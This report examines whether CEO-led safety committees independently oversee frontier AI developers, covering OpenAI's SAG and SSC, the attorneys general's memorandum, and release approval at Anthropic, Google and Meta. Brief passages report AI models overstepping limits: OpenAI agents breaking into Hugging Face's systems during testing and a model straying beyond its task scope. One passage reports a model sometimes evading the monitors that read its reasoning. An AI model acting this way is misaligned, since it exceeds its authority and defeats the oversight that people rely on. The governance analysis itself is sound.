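# Can CEO-led safety committees give independent oversight of frontier AI developers?

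## How a safety decision at an AI company reaches its board

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each has published a safety framework, which is a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require, and who decides whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. These decisions usually pass through one or more committees, some made up of employees and others of company directors. The chief executive (CEO) may chair a committee, help to lead it as a member, or have the final word on its recommendations. A committee that the CEO leads in any of these ways is a CEO-led safety committee.

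A chief executive is responsible for the company's growth, and at an AI developer much of that growth comes from new models. Having the same person review whether those models are safe raises an old problem of corporate governance. How independent the review can be depends on how these companies reach their decisions, what a board can do about them, and what "independent" means, since people use the word in several ways.

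### One model, from testing to release

OpenAI has published its procedure in enough detail to follow a single model through it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability to speed up AI research. It is concerned with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each kind of capability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a danger with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development.

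Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that seldom refuses dangerous requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They set warning levels for the tests in advance, and the results go into a Capabilities Report. Who does this work is now disputed. The *Financial Times* reported the break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

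The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attacks by outside experts. For a model over a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The SAG then asks for more evidence or recommends release, stronger safeguards, or narrower terms of release.

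OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can only make recommendations. The final decision belongs to "the CEO or a person designated by them", who may accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the SAG's members and chair, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI states explicitly that the SAG has no power to "filibuster".

OpenAI's directors are the last step in the process. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can see the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the text of the framework does not require OpenAI to wait for the directors before a release.

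GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, went through testing of this kind. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so they built a new set from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to be rated at that level, and disclosed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections. On a set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's public test report, the *GPT-6 Astra System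 Card* (2026), lists outside organisations that took part, including SecureBio for biology and Irregular for cybersecurity. The system card also reports that when testers told the model to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded.

The public record contains less about the decision itself than about the evidence behind it. OpenAI attributes the decision only to "we", and neither the announcement of 1 September nor the company's *Safety overview* (2026), issued on launch day, names the person who approved the release or mentions the SAG or the SSC.

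The process can also end in a refusal, even though OpenAI's written procedure leaves the final decision to the chief executive. Later that month the company held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the model was held back because the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks.

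AI companies make safety decisions before release as well as at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal use and external release as separate stages, each with its own precautions. OpenAI made some of the weightier choices about Astra well before launch. During a hacking test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back one large training run until 28 August. A committee that meets only to consider launches would review such choices late.

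OpenAI can also change the framework itself. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and in August 2026, with Astra close to that level, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a rewrite was under way. Under the 2025 text, changes to the framework follow the same process as releases, in which the SAG reviews them and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. The chief executive therefore applies the thresholds and, unless the board steps in, also decides where they are set. In a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI commits to presenting material changes to the SSC.

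### Boards, management and two kinds of committee

A company's board of directors holds the highest authority in its day-to-day governance, above the chief executive. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023), the board of an AI company sets strategic priorities, is responsible for overseeing risk, and can replace senior executives. Management is the executives and staff who run the business. Many directors work only part-time, so they rely on management for information, as Schuett and colleagues point out. The board hires the chief executive and can dismiss him or her, but in many companies the chief executive is also a director.

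A board committee is a group of directors to which the board gives part of its oversight work. A management committee is a group of executives or staff who run or advise on part of the business and answer to the chief executive. A committee's name may not show which kind it is, so it helps to ask who could abolish it. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, introduced its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in consecutive sentences, and a casual reader could confuse their roles. The SAG gets its authority from the chief executive, who can overrule it and choose its next members, while the SSC gets its authority from the board, which can overrule the chief executive.

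A body called a "board" may also lack power over the company. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, as Schuett and colleagues recount. A board of directors could have dismissed the chief executive.

OpenAI has several boards of directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has a board, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is now a committee of that board. OpenAI Group, the business, has another. A third, at OpenAI Ireland, oversees risk under European rules.

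"CEO-led" can describe three arrangements. First, the chief executive may chair the safety body. Chairs usually settle what a committee discusses and for how long, and some have more power, such as the chair of the SAG, who makes any final decision the group needs. Second, the chief executive may be an ordinary member, as Sam Altman was on the first Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) announced that May with another director, Bret Taylor, as chair. An ordinary member can lose a vote, although colleagues may speak less freely about an executive's plans when the executive is in the room. Third, the chief executive may stay off the body and decide on its advice, as the *Preparedness Framework* provides for the SAG. Nobody can outvote a chief executive in that position. Attendance at meetings is therefore a poor measure of how much the chief executive controls.

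### Independent of what?

Suppose a venture investor sits on an AI developer's board. She is independent in the sense that she has never worked for the company and the chief executive cannot cut her pay or end her career. But her fund owns a large stake in the company, so it loses money for every month that a new model is delayed.

She is independent of the executives but not of the company's commercial interest. A reviewer is independent of the executives if they cannot hire, reward, promote or dismiss the reviewer, and independent of the commercial interest if the reviewer gains nothing from the model's success in the market. The reverse is also possible. A safety researcher with a fixed salary and no shares may have little to gain from a launch but still owe her job to the person who wants it.

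Another kind of independence is independence from the decision under review, which reviewers have only if they took no part in making it. A retired professor with no shares and no ties to management still lacks it if he voted for a launch date in June and has to judge the safety case for that launch in September. Overlapping boards make this conflict more likely. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Bret Taylor chairs both its own board and that of OpenAI Group. If he had helped approve a plan for the business, he would lack this kind of independence when the Foundation reviewed it, however distant he was from the executives.

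A director can pass the tests of independence set by laws and stock exchange rules while lacking one of these three kinds of independence. A legal duty can partly make up for this. When OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers the most important to be a rule that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders, when they make safety and security decisions. The rule limits the reasons directors may act on but does not change their own shareholdings, so its effect depends on whether anyone can tell which reasons they acted on.

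### Three lines

Many large companies in other industries divide the work of managing risk among three groups, or "lines". Schuett (2023) describes this scheme in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The first line makes the product, serves the customers, and has primary responsibility for managing the risks it takes in doing so. The second line supports the first with expertise, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. In a bank, the loan officers are the first line, the risk department is the second, and the internal auditors are the third.

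Internal auditors are company employees, but they report to the board and are organisationally separate from senior management. Part-time directors who would otherwise hear about risk only from executives therefore get a second source of information. Schuett notes that most listed companies have adopted the three lines model, that it has critics, and that senior managers can capture internal auditors as they can any other employee.

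The teams that build and sell models at an AI developer are clearly the first line. The SAG seems to be the second line, since its task is to question what those teams propose, but it fits that role only loosely because its members are company leaders, and some may run teams whose work it reviews. The chief executive heads both lines. OpenAI's written procedure for release decisions gives roles to the SAG, the chief executive and the directors, but not to internal audit. The chief executive therefore settles disagreements between the first and second lines, and may well be the one who tells the directors about them.

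### Five tests of an oversight body

Titles and organisation charts reveal little, so comparing safety bodies requires more specific questions. Schuett and colleagues discuss ethics boards in terms of their responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. For bodies that a chief executive leads or advises, a slightly different set of five questions is more useful.

The first is membership, meaning who sits on the body and which of the three kinds of independence each member has. The second is information, because a committee that can demand any report, as the SSC can, may still miss an important one if nobody tells its members it exists.

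Oversight bodies also differ in their power to stop a decision. Some can only advise, some can reverse a decision afterwards, and some can prevent it from taking effect. Schuett warns that AI models can spread rapidly and that it is hard to keep a model from doing harm once it is in use, so the difference between reversing a release and preventing it is unusually large. If a board reverses a release a week later, the reversal may have little effect.

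Appointment covers who chooses the members, who pays them and who can remove them. Members of the SAG serve one-year terms, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to reappoint them, which may discourage them from disagreeing often.

The last test is whether anyone outside the company examines its claims, and who picks the examiner. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI brings in third parties to evaluate a model when it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". In April 2026, Anthropic changed its policy so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewers it selects. The Trust can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

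## OpenAI's safety committee with and without its chief executive

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) for the committee's first sixteen weeks, in the summer of 2024, when it could only make recommendations. Since then the committee has had no executives as members and has been able to delay a model's release. Comparing the two periods is useful for judging what a chief executive's presence changes, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI changed the committee's powers and membership at the same time.

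### Sixteen weeks with Altman as a member

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, six months after it dismissed Altman and he returned within days. The company had recently begun training its next frontier model. Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor, the chair; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Altman. Five OpenAI employees also had seats: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June when he became a director.

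The committee had 90 days to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes and propose improvements. Its proposals went to the full board, where Altman also sat, and OpenAI promised to publish those it adopted. OpenAI said the committee would advise on "critical safety and security decisions" across its projects, and that the company welcomed "a robust debate".

In *OpenAI announces new safety board*, Morris (2024) reported in *Fortune* that Altman would lead the committee, and mentioned Taylor only as chairman of the company's board. Taylor in fact chaired the committee too, but OpenAI had encouraged the mistake by announcing that the committee was "led by" four directors, including Altman, its chief executive.

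The number of employees on the committee was arguably more important than who chaired it. Altman and five people who worked under him held six of the nine original seats. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether the staff members could vote. If they could, Altman and his subordinates had a majority on the body reviewing their own work. If only directors could vote, the three outside directors could outvote Altman.

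Critics objected to the conflict of interest, and the timing strengthened their objection. Less than ten days earlier, OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI systems, and the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". The new committee's first job was to examine those same processes, which Altman had been running. A reviewer would need independence from him more than from any other executive, and he had taken part in many of the decisions under review. The committee's staff members were also in an awkward position. The head of preparedness, for example, had to help judge OpenAI's preparedness work alongside his own chief executive, although he also knew that work better than any outside director could.

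### The change of September 2024

OpenAI published the committee's recommendations on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). One was to make the committee "an independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Altman, Taylor and the five staff members were not on the new list of members. OpenAI did not comment on their departure. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, interpreted the departure as a response to the concerns about conflicts of interest.

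A committee that included the chief executive had therefore recommended a stronger committee without him. This is evidence in favour of executive involvement, but it is weak, because the committee had faced public criticism since it was formed and OpenAI did not say in its update who had proposed the change or whether Altman had supported it.

The committee's powers changed more than its membership. Company leaders would now brief it on the safety evaluations of every major release. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", and could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns. It would also receive regular reports on models already in use. It had begun by reviewing the safety tests of o1, which OpenAI launched that month.

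After Altman left the committee, he still had a part in overseeing launches, because he remained a director and the full board shared that oversight. The staff who ran the tests also left the committee, so its remaining members depended on briefings from the company's leaders, supplemented by regular contact with the safety and security teams. On the five tests of an oversight body, the committee improved on membership and on the power to stop a decision, but it may have become weaker on information.

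OpenAI also promised in September 2024 to build a single safety framework for launches, which the SSC would approve. The *Preparedness Framework* it published seven months later does not require the committee's approval and leaves changes to the chief executive, though OpenAI may well have asked for that approval anyway.

### What two attorneys general obtained

Until OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, the committee's powers rested on a resolution of OpenAI's own board, which the board could rewrite. OpenAI first proposed a plan that would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). State attorneys general supervise charities, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The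 attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to keep the non-profit in control, and each set conditions for allowing the restructuring. California's conditions are in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware announced very similar ones the next day.

The SSC may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive could have limited the committee's power by deciding where the thresholds are set. The committee can also act on dangers outside the short list in the *Preparedness Framework*. For example, it could hold back a chatbot that harmed its users' mental health, even if the chatbot crossed none of the framework's thresholds. Kolter evidently reads his role this way, since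 he named the effects of AI on people's mental health as one of the committee's subjects in an interview with O'Brien (2025), *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*.

The memorandum also requires OpenAI Group, the business, to sign a contract with the OpenAI Foundation that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. This could be stronger than a power to delay, because the company would have to wait for the committee's consent even if the committee had not noticed a problem and objected in time. But the memorandum defines the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, so its strength depends on what that practice was. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to publish the contract's wording and the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

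OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation requires the company's directors and the members of the SSC to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. Under this rule, a director may not oppose delaying a release because the delay would cost shareholders money, but may argue that it would keep a useful medical tool from patients, since OpenAI's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. An honest director needs to be able to make that argument, but one who cares mainly about revenue could make it too. OpenAI has also not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain asked, for instance, whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

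The memorandum also says that Kolter, as chair of the SSC, must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of OpenAI Group. He may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive and any other safety information they are given. He can therefore follow the company's commercial plans without voting on them, so he does not later have to review a decision he helped to make.

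Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They also gave someone outside the company standing to object if OpenAI weakened the committee. OpenAI must now give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, though this clause does not let the attorney general veto the change. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes about it.

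Observers disagreed about how much this would matter in practice. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because nobody had shown that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His objection was reasonable at the time. When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential.

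### Has the committee ever delayed a release?

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had delayed models. He was giving evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit that OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk brought over its turn towards profit. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". It had also asked questions or requested more data before its final review "many other times", which had also delayed a model. He added that the company had not resisted.

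This is the best public evidence about the SSC, and it answers Weissman in large part. It shows that the committee has used its power since Altman left it, and that OpenAI complied. Kolter's mention of a "final review" also suggests that the committee looks at important models before release, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not require.

The published excerpts of Kolter's testimony do not identify the two models, the committee's concerns or the length of the delays. It is also unclear whether Altman wanted to release the models at the time or already had doubts. The requests would show the committee overcoming a chief executive only if he wanted to release them. Kolter spoke of requests in his testimony, and in the interview with O'Brien he described an ability to "request delays", although the memorandum gives the committee the power to require them. A request that the company always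 grants is as effective as an order, but the lack of resistance could also mean that the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept. No public record shows the SSC blocking a model outright, or ordering a delay that the chief executive opposed.

OpenAI's best-known delays came after the testimony and do not settle the matter. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. In September, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI presented both delays as its own decisions, and outsiders cannot tell whether the committee insisted on them or Altman chose them. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose, in the annual mission report that the memorandum requires,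 when and how the committee used its authority.

### A disagreement between the SAG and the chief executive

The decision-making chain has not changed since Kolter's testimony. In November, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described it as the *Preparedness Framework* does, with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advising and Altman or his delegate deciding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, refers readers to the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company approves releases. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, has no section on who decides.

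The April 2025 framework predates the restructuring and differs from the memorandum on one important point. Under the framework, the SSC reviews decisions and the full board may reverse them, while the memorandum says the SSC can halt a release itself.

Suppose a new model crosses the High threshold for biology. OpenAI has built a monitor to catch dangerous laboratory questions, but tests show it misses one in ten. The SAG recommends releasing the model only to laboratories that OpenAI has vetted, then to everyone after three more weeks of work on the monitor. Altman wants a general release on Thursday, because a rival has just released a similar model and he thinks the added danger is small.

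The Safety Advisory Group cannot stop the chief executive from going ahead, since he may accept any remaining risk. The framework does set conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a competitor's model. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. But the chief executive makes all final decisions, so he would also judge whether OpenAI had met these conditions.

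The SAG's objection would leave some record. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. The company also commits to publishing its reasons for releasing a major model. The framework does not require the chief executive to answer the SAG in writing or to tell the SSC that he has overruled it.

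Because this is a major release, the company's leaders must brief the SSC, and the case now depends on what they tell it. If they report the SAG's objection, the members can ask for the test results and form their own view. If they report only that the safeguards have been reviewed and the remaining risk accepted, the members could still demand the SAG's full recommendation, but they would need some reason to ask. Kolter's observer seat on the commercial board helps only if that board discusses the dispute.

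Suppose the committee learns of the objection and agrees with the SAG. If only the framework applied, the matter would go to the full board, where Altman has a seat and nearly every other director also serves on the commercial board. Under the memorandum, the committee could restrict the release on its own. The committee would have a much stronger case that the memorandum applies, because it is the later document and OpenAI signed it with a state attorney general. If the company went ahead anyway, the Foundation could remove directors of OpenAI Group, and California could go to court, but both would take far longer than the days left before the launch. If the approval right means what it seems to mean, it is therefore the committee's most valuable power, because OpenAI would have to wait for consent and could not get its way just by acting first.

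The committee might instead agree with Altman. OpenAI would then release the model on Thursday, and the public would probably never learn that the SAG had objected. This could be a good outcome, since people outside management would have heard the objection and weighed it. But outsiders could not tell this apart from a case in which the committee never heard the objection.

If the SAG were satisfied but Altman were unwilling to launch, the model would not be released, and the SSC, whose role is to check decisions to go ahead, would have no launch to review.

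It is less clear where earlier decisions about a model fit in this chain. The SSC may oversee OpenAI's practices in both "model development and deployment", but the briefings OpenAI promised in 2024 concern major releases. If the dispute had been about giving the model to thousands of OpenAI's own staff, or about resuming a training run, the published documents would not guarantee that the committee heard of it beforehand. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during internal testing. OpenAI has assigned the SSC to oversee its investigation of that incident, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the failures that led up to it.

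### Directors with seats on both boards

Kolter was at first the only director of the Foundation who did not also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. The two attorneys general gave the company a year to find a second. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Axios, in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, reported that he had joined both boards, but the Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's.

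Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. He will recuse himself there from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal is meant to protect the government's work from his connection with OpenAI, and it does not limit what he can do on the SSC. However, the government loses the help of one of its specialists in evaluating models.

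If the other members have stayed, the SSC now has five members, three of whom also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement is better than earlier proposals that would have left the non-profit mainly to hand out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". These directors may also have to review plans they approved on the commercial board. The appointments of David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026 have added to the concern because both men run companies that are OpenAI customers, as Not For Private Gain pointed out.

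OpenAI's defenders argue, among other things, that a director who sits on both boards has no conflicting legal duties on safety, because on both she may consider only the mission. This is correct as a description of her duties, and the rule also covers a financial interest that Kolter and Christiano share with the other directors. The Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered the company's value would also reduce the money the Foundation has to give away. Directors may not consider that loss, because the rule excludes stockholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a stockholder. But Aprill worries about directors who sincerely believe they are following the rule. The memorandum's remedy is annual training for directors who serve on both boards, which OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer, an employee of the company they oversee,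 helps to provide.

A more practical argument for including commercial directors on the committee is that they know the company's plans and budgets, while a committee of outsiders might learn of a launch too late to affect it. This argument was reasonable before OpenAI gave Kolter and Christiano observer seats on the commercial board. They can now learn what the commercial directors learn without voting, which suggests that a safety committee could stay informed without sharing members with that board.

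The strongest reply is the committee's record. When Kolter testified in May 2026, he was its only member without a seat on the commercial board, yet it had asked for two delays and caused others. Overlapping membership therefore does not make a committee useless. But the record cannot show how these directors would act if a delay were long and expensive and the chief executive opposed it. Kolter and Christiano would then need the vote of at least one colleague from the commercial board, assuming the committee decides by majority.

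They would also need to know enough to argue with management, and the shortage of staff may matter as much here as the overlap. When OpenAI made its commitments in 2025, Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's group could hire its own staff. Ten months later, a review by Not For Private Gain, which Calvin co-wrote, found no public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety". In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting assessors from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If their findings reach the committee directly, these assessors could give it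 a source of information other than management.

The memorandum also lets the Foundation ask OpenAI Group for staff and technical help free of charge. If the two disagree about how much is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. That board could therefore insist that the SSC have its own analysts, but most of its directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which would pay for the analysts.

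## Who approves model releases at other AI developers

Executives also decide on releases at Anthropic and Meta, although the chief executive is not always one of them. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides with one other official. At Meta, the chief AI officer decides with a subordinate official. Google does not name the people who decide. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI issued new versions of their safety frameworks in 2026, so many published accounts of who decides at these companies are out of date.

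### Anthropic

The main document under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. It sets out how dangerous Anthropic's models are, what protections they have, and why the company believes their benefits justify the remaining risk. The company's own experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and their comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the directors.

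Anthropic's directors usually learn of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The policy requires both executives to approve, so on a literal reading either could block a release. But its governance section does not specify who appoints or can remove the officer. An officer whom the chief executive could replace would find it hard to keep refusing approval.

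The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in it. Suppose that a new Anthropic model could help people make biological weapons, and that a rival already sells an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic might make the marginal argument that its own release would add little danger, and a company under commercial pressure could easily come to rely on this argument. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the approval rule as applying when a decision rests partly on such an argument. The current policy is narrower because it requires the argument to play a "major role". The executives would probably be the first to judge whether it does, although the directors see the report and could object that Anthropic should have asked them.

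The board that receives these reports includes executives. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, Dario Amodei is a director and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board. The Trust's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, receive the same reports.

Anthropic's directors have more control over the rules than over individual releases. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. Amodei therefore cannot lower a threshold on his own to let a model through. At OpenAI, the chief executive approves policy changes himself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer still makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which can matter as much as the policy's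 wording.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that speeds up AI research enough to double the rate of progress. If a Risk Report covers a model over this threshold and the public version omits important information, Anthropic must have an outside expert review the full report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a test report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the rule on outside review refers to a model that crosses the threshold, so the practical effect of the announcement depends partly on how Anthropic interprets its own policy.

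Anthropic had already let outsiders examine its judgement on this subject. METR, a research group that tests AI models, had access to a private version of the August report and to other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published this view even though Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the review. However, the review did not appear until November, about three months after the report.

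Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also describes how the company reviews models before its own staff use them. OpenAI's published documents do not guarantee that directors are told anything at that stage. Another section of the report contains Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment, which may catch errors but is hardly independent, since Claude is Anthropic's own model.

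### Google

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff test a model for dangerous capabilities and estimate the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For the most dangerous capabilities, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. Google releases the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The same rule applies to high-risk uses inside the company.

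This approval rightly has to come before the release, but Google does not say whether the "function" is one executive, a committee or a group of directors. Google DeepMind has internal councils for reviewing safety, but the current framework names none of them. In its one-paragraph section on governance, Google says that responsibilities are "clearly defined" but does not define them. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI criticised Google for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The paragraph was nevertheless an addition, as *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) lists a description of internal governance among the six changes in this version, which was still the newest in September.

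It is also unclear what Google's directors receive. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework, and these bodies may or may not include the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Reporting lines for the people who assess risk have changed too. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described a plan to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Moving reviewers away from the people who build the models could in principle make them more independent, but a lobbying department has its own reasons to want reassuring assessments.

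When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may take into account that similar models with weak safeguards are already available. No higher body has to approve a release that relies on this reasoning. At OpenAI, the chief executive judges whether a competitor's release justifies lower safeguards. Of the three companies, only Anthropic requires its directors to approve a decision that depends heavily on what competitors have done.

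### Meta

Meta is more specific than Google about who decides. In April 2026, it replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta calls more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under the new framework, staff first assess the model without its safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign it a risk level, which determines the protections it needs. After staff add these protections and assess the remaining risk, either official may ask for more tests, demand stronger safeguards or approve the release. A later section requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for releases, so the director probably cannot approve one against that officer's wishes.

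Meta's chief executive has no stated part in this process, so the review is not CEO-led, but the conflict of interest is much the same. The Chief AI Officer oversees all the testing, supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, and is responsible for giving that director enough staff, money and computing power. The director is therefore not independent of the executives or, presumably, of the company's commercial interest. Because the decision is made one level below the chief executive, a worried employee can appeal to someone higher, but only to a person responsible for the growth of the whole company.

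Meta has an internal governance function that periodically reviews how the company manages risk. The board oversees "product and regulatory compliance" in general. The framework's accountability section does not require the executives to send directors a risk assessment or tell them about a release.

The two companies also differ in how they handle complaints. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. All reports would ultimately reach the governance function and both officials who approve releases, so a complaint that the Chief AI Officer had approved a model too early would reach the Chief AI Officer. At Anthropic, a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member, and the board receives a quarterly update on all such reports.

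### Microsoft, xAI and G42

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), which shares its title with a separate OpenAI document, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, advanced autonomy and loss of control. Its governance section addresses "risk-informed" deployment decisions and, under a separate heading, oversight and reporting channels.

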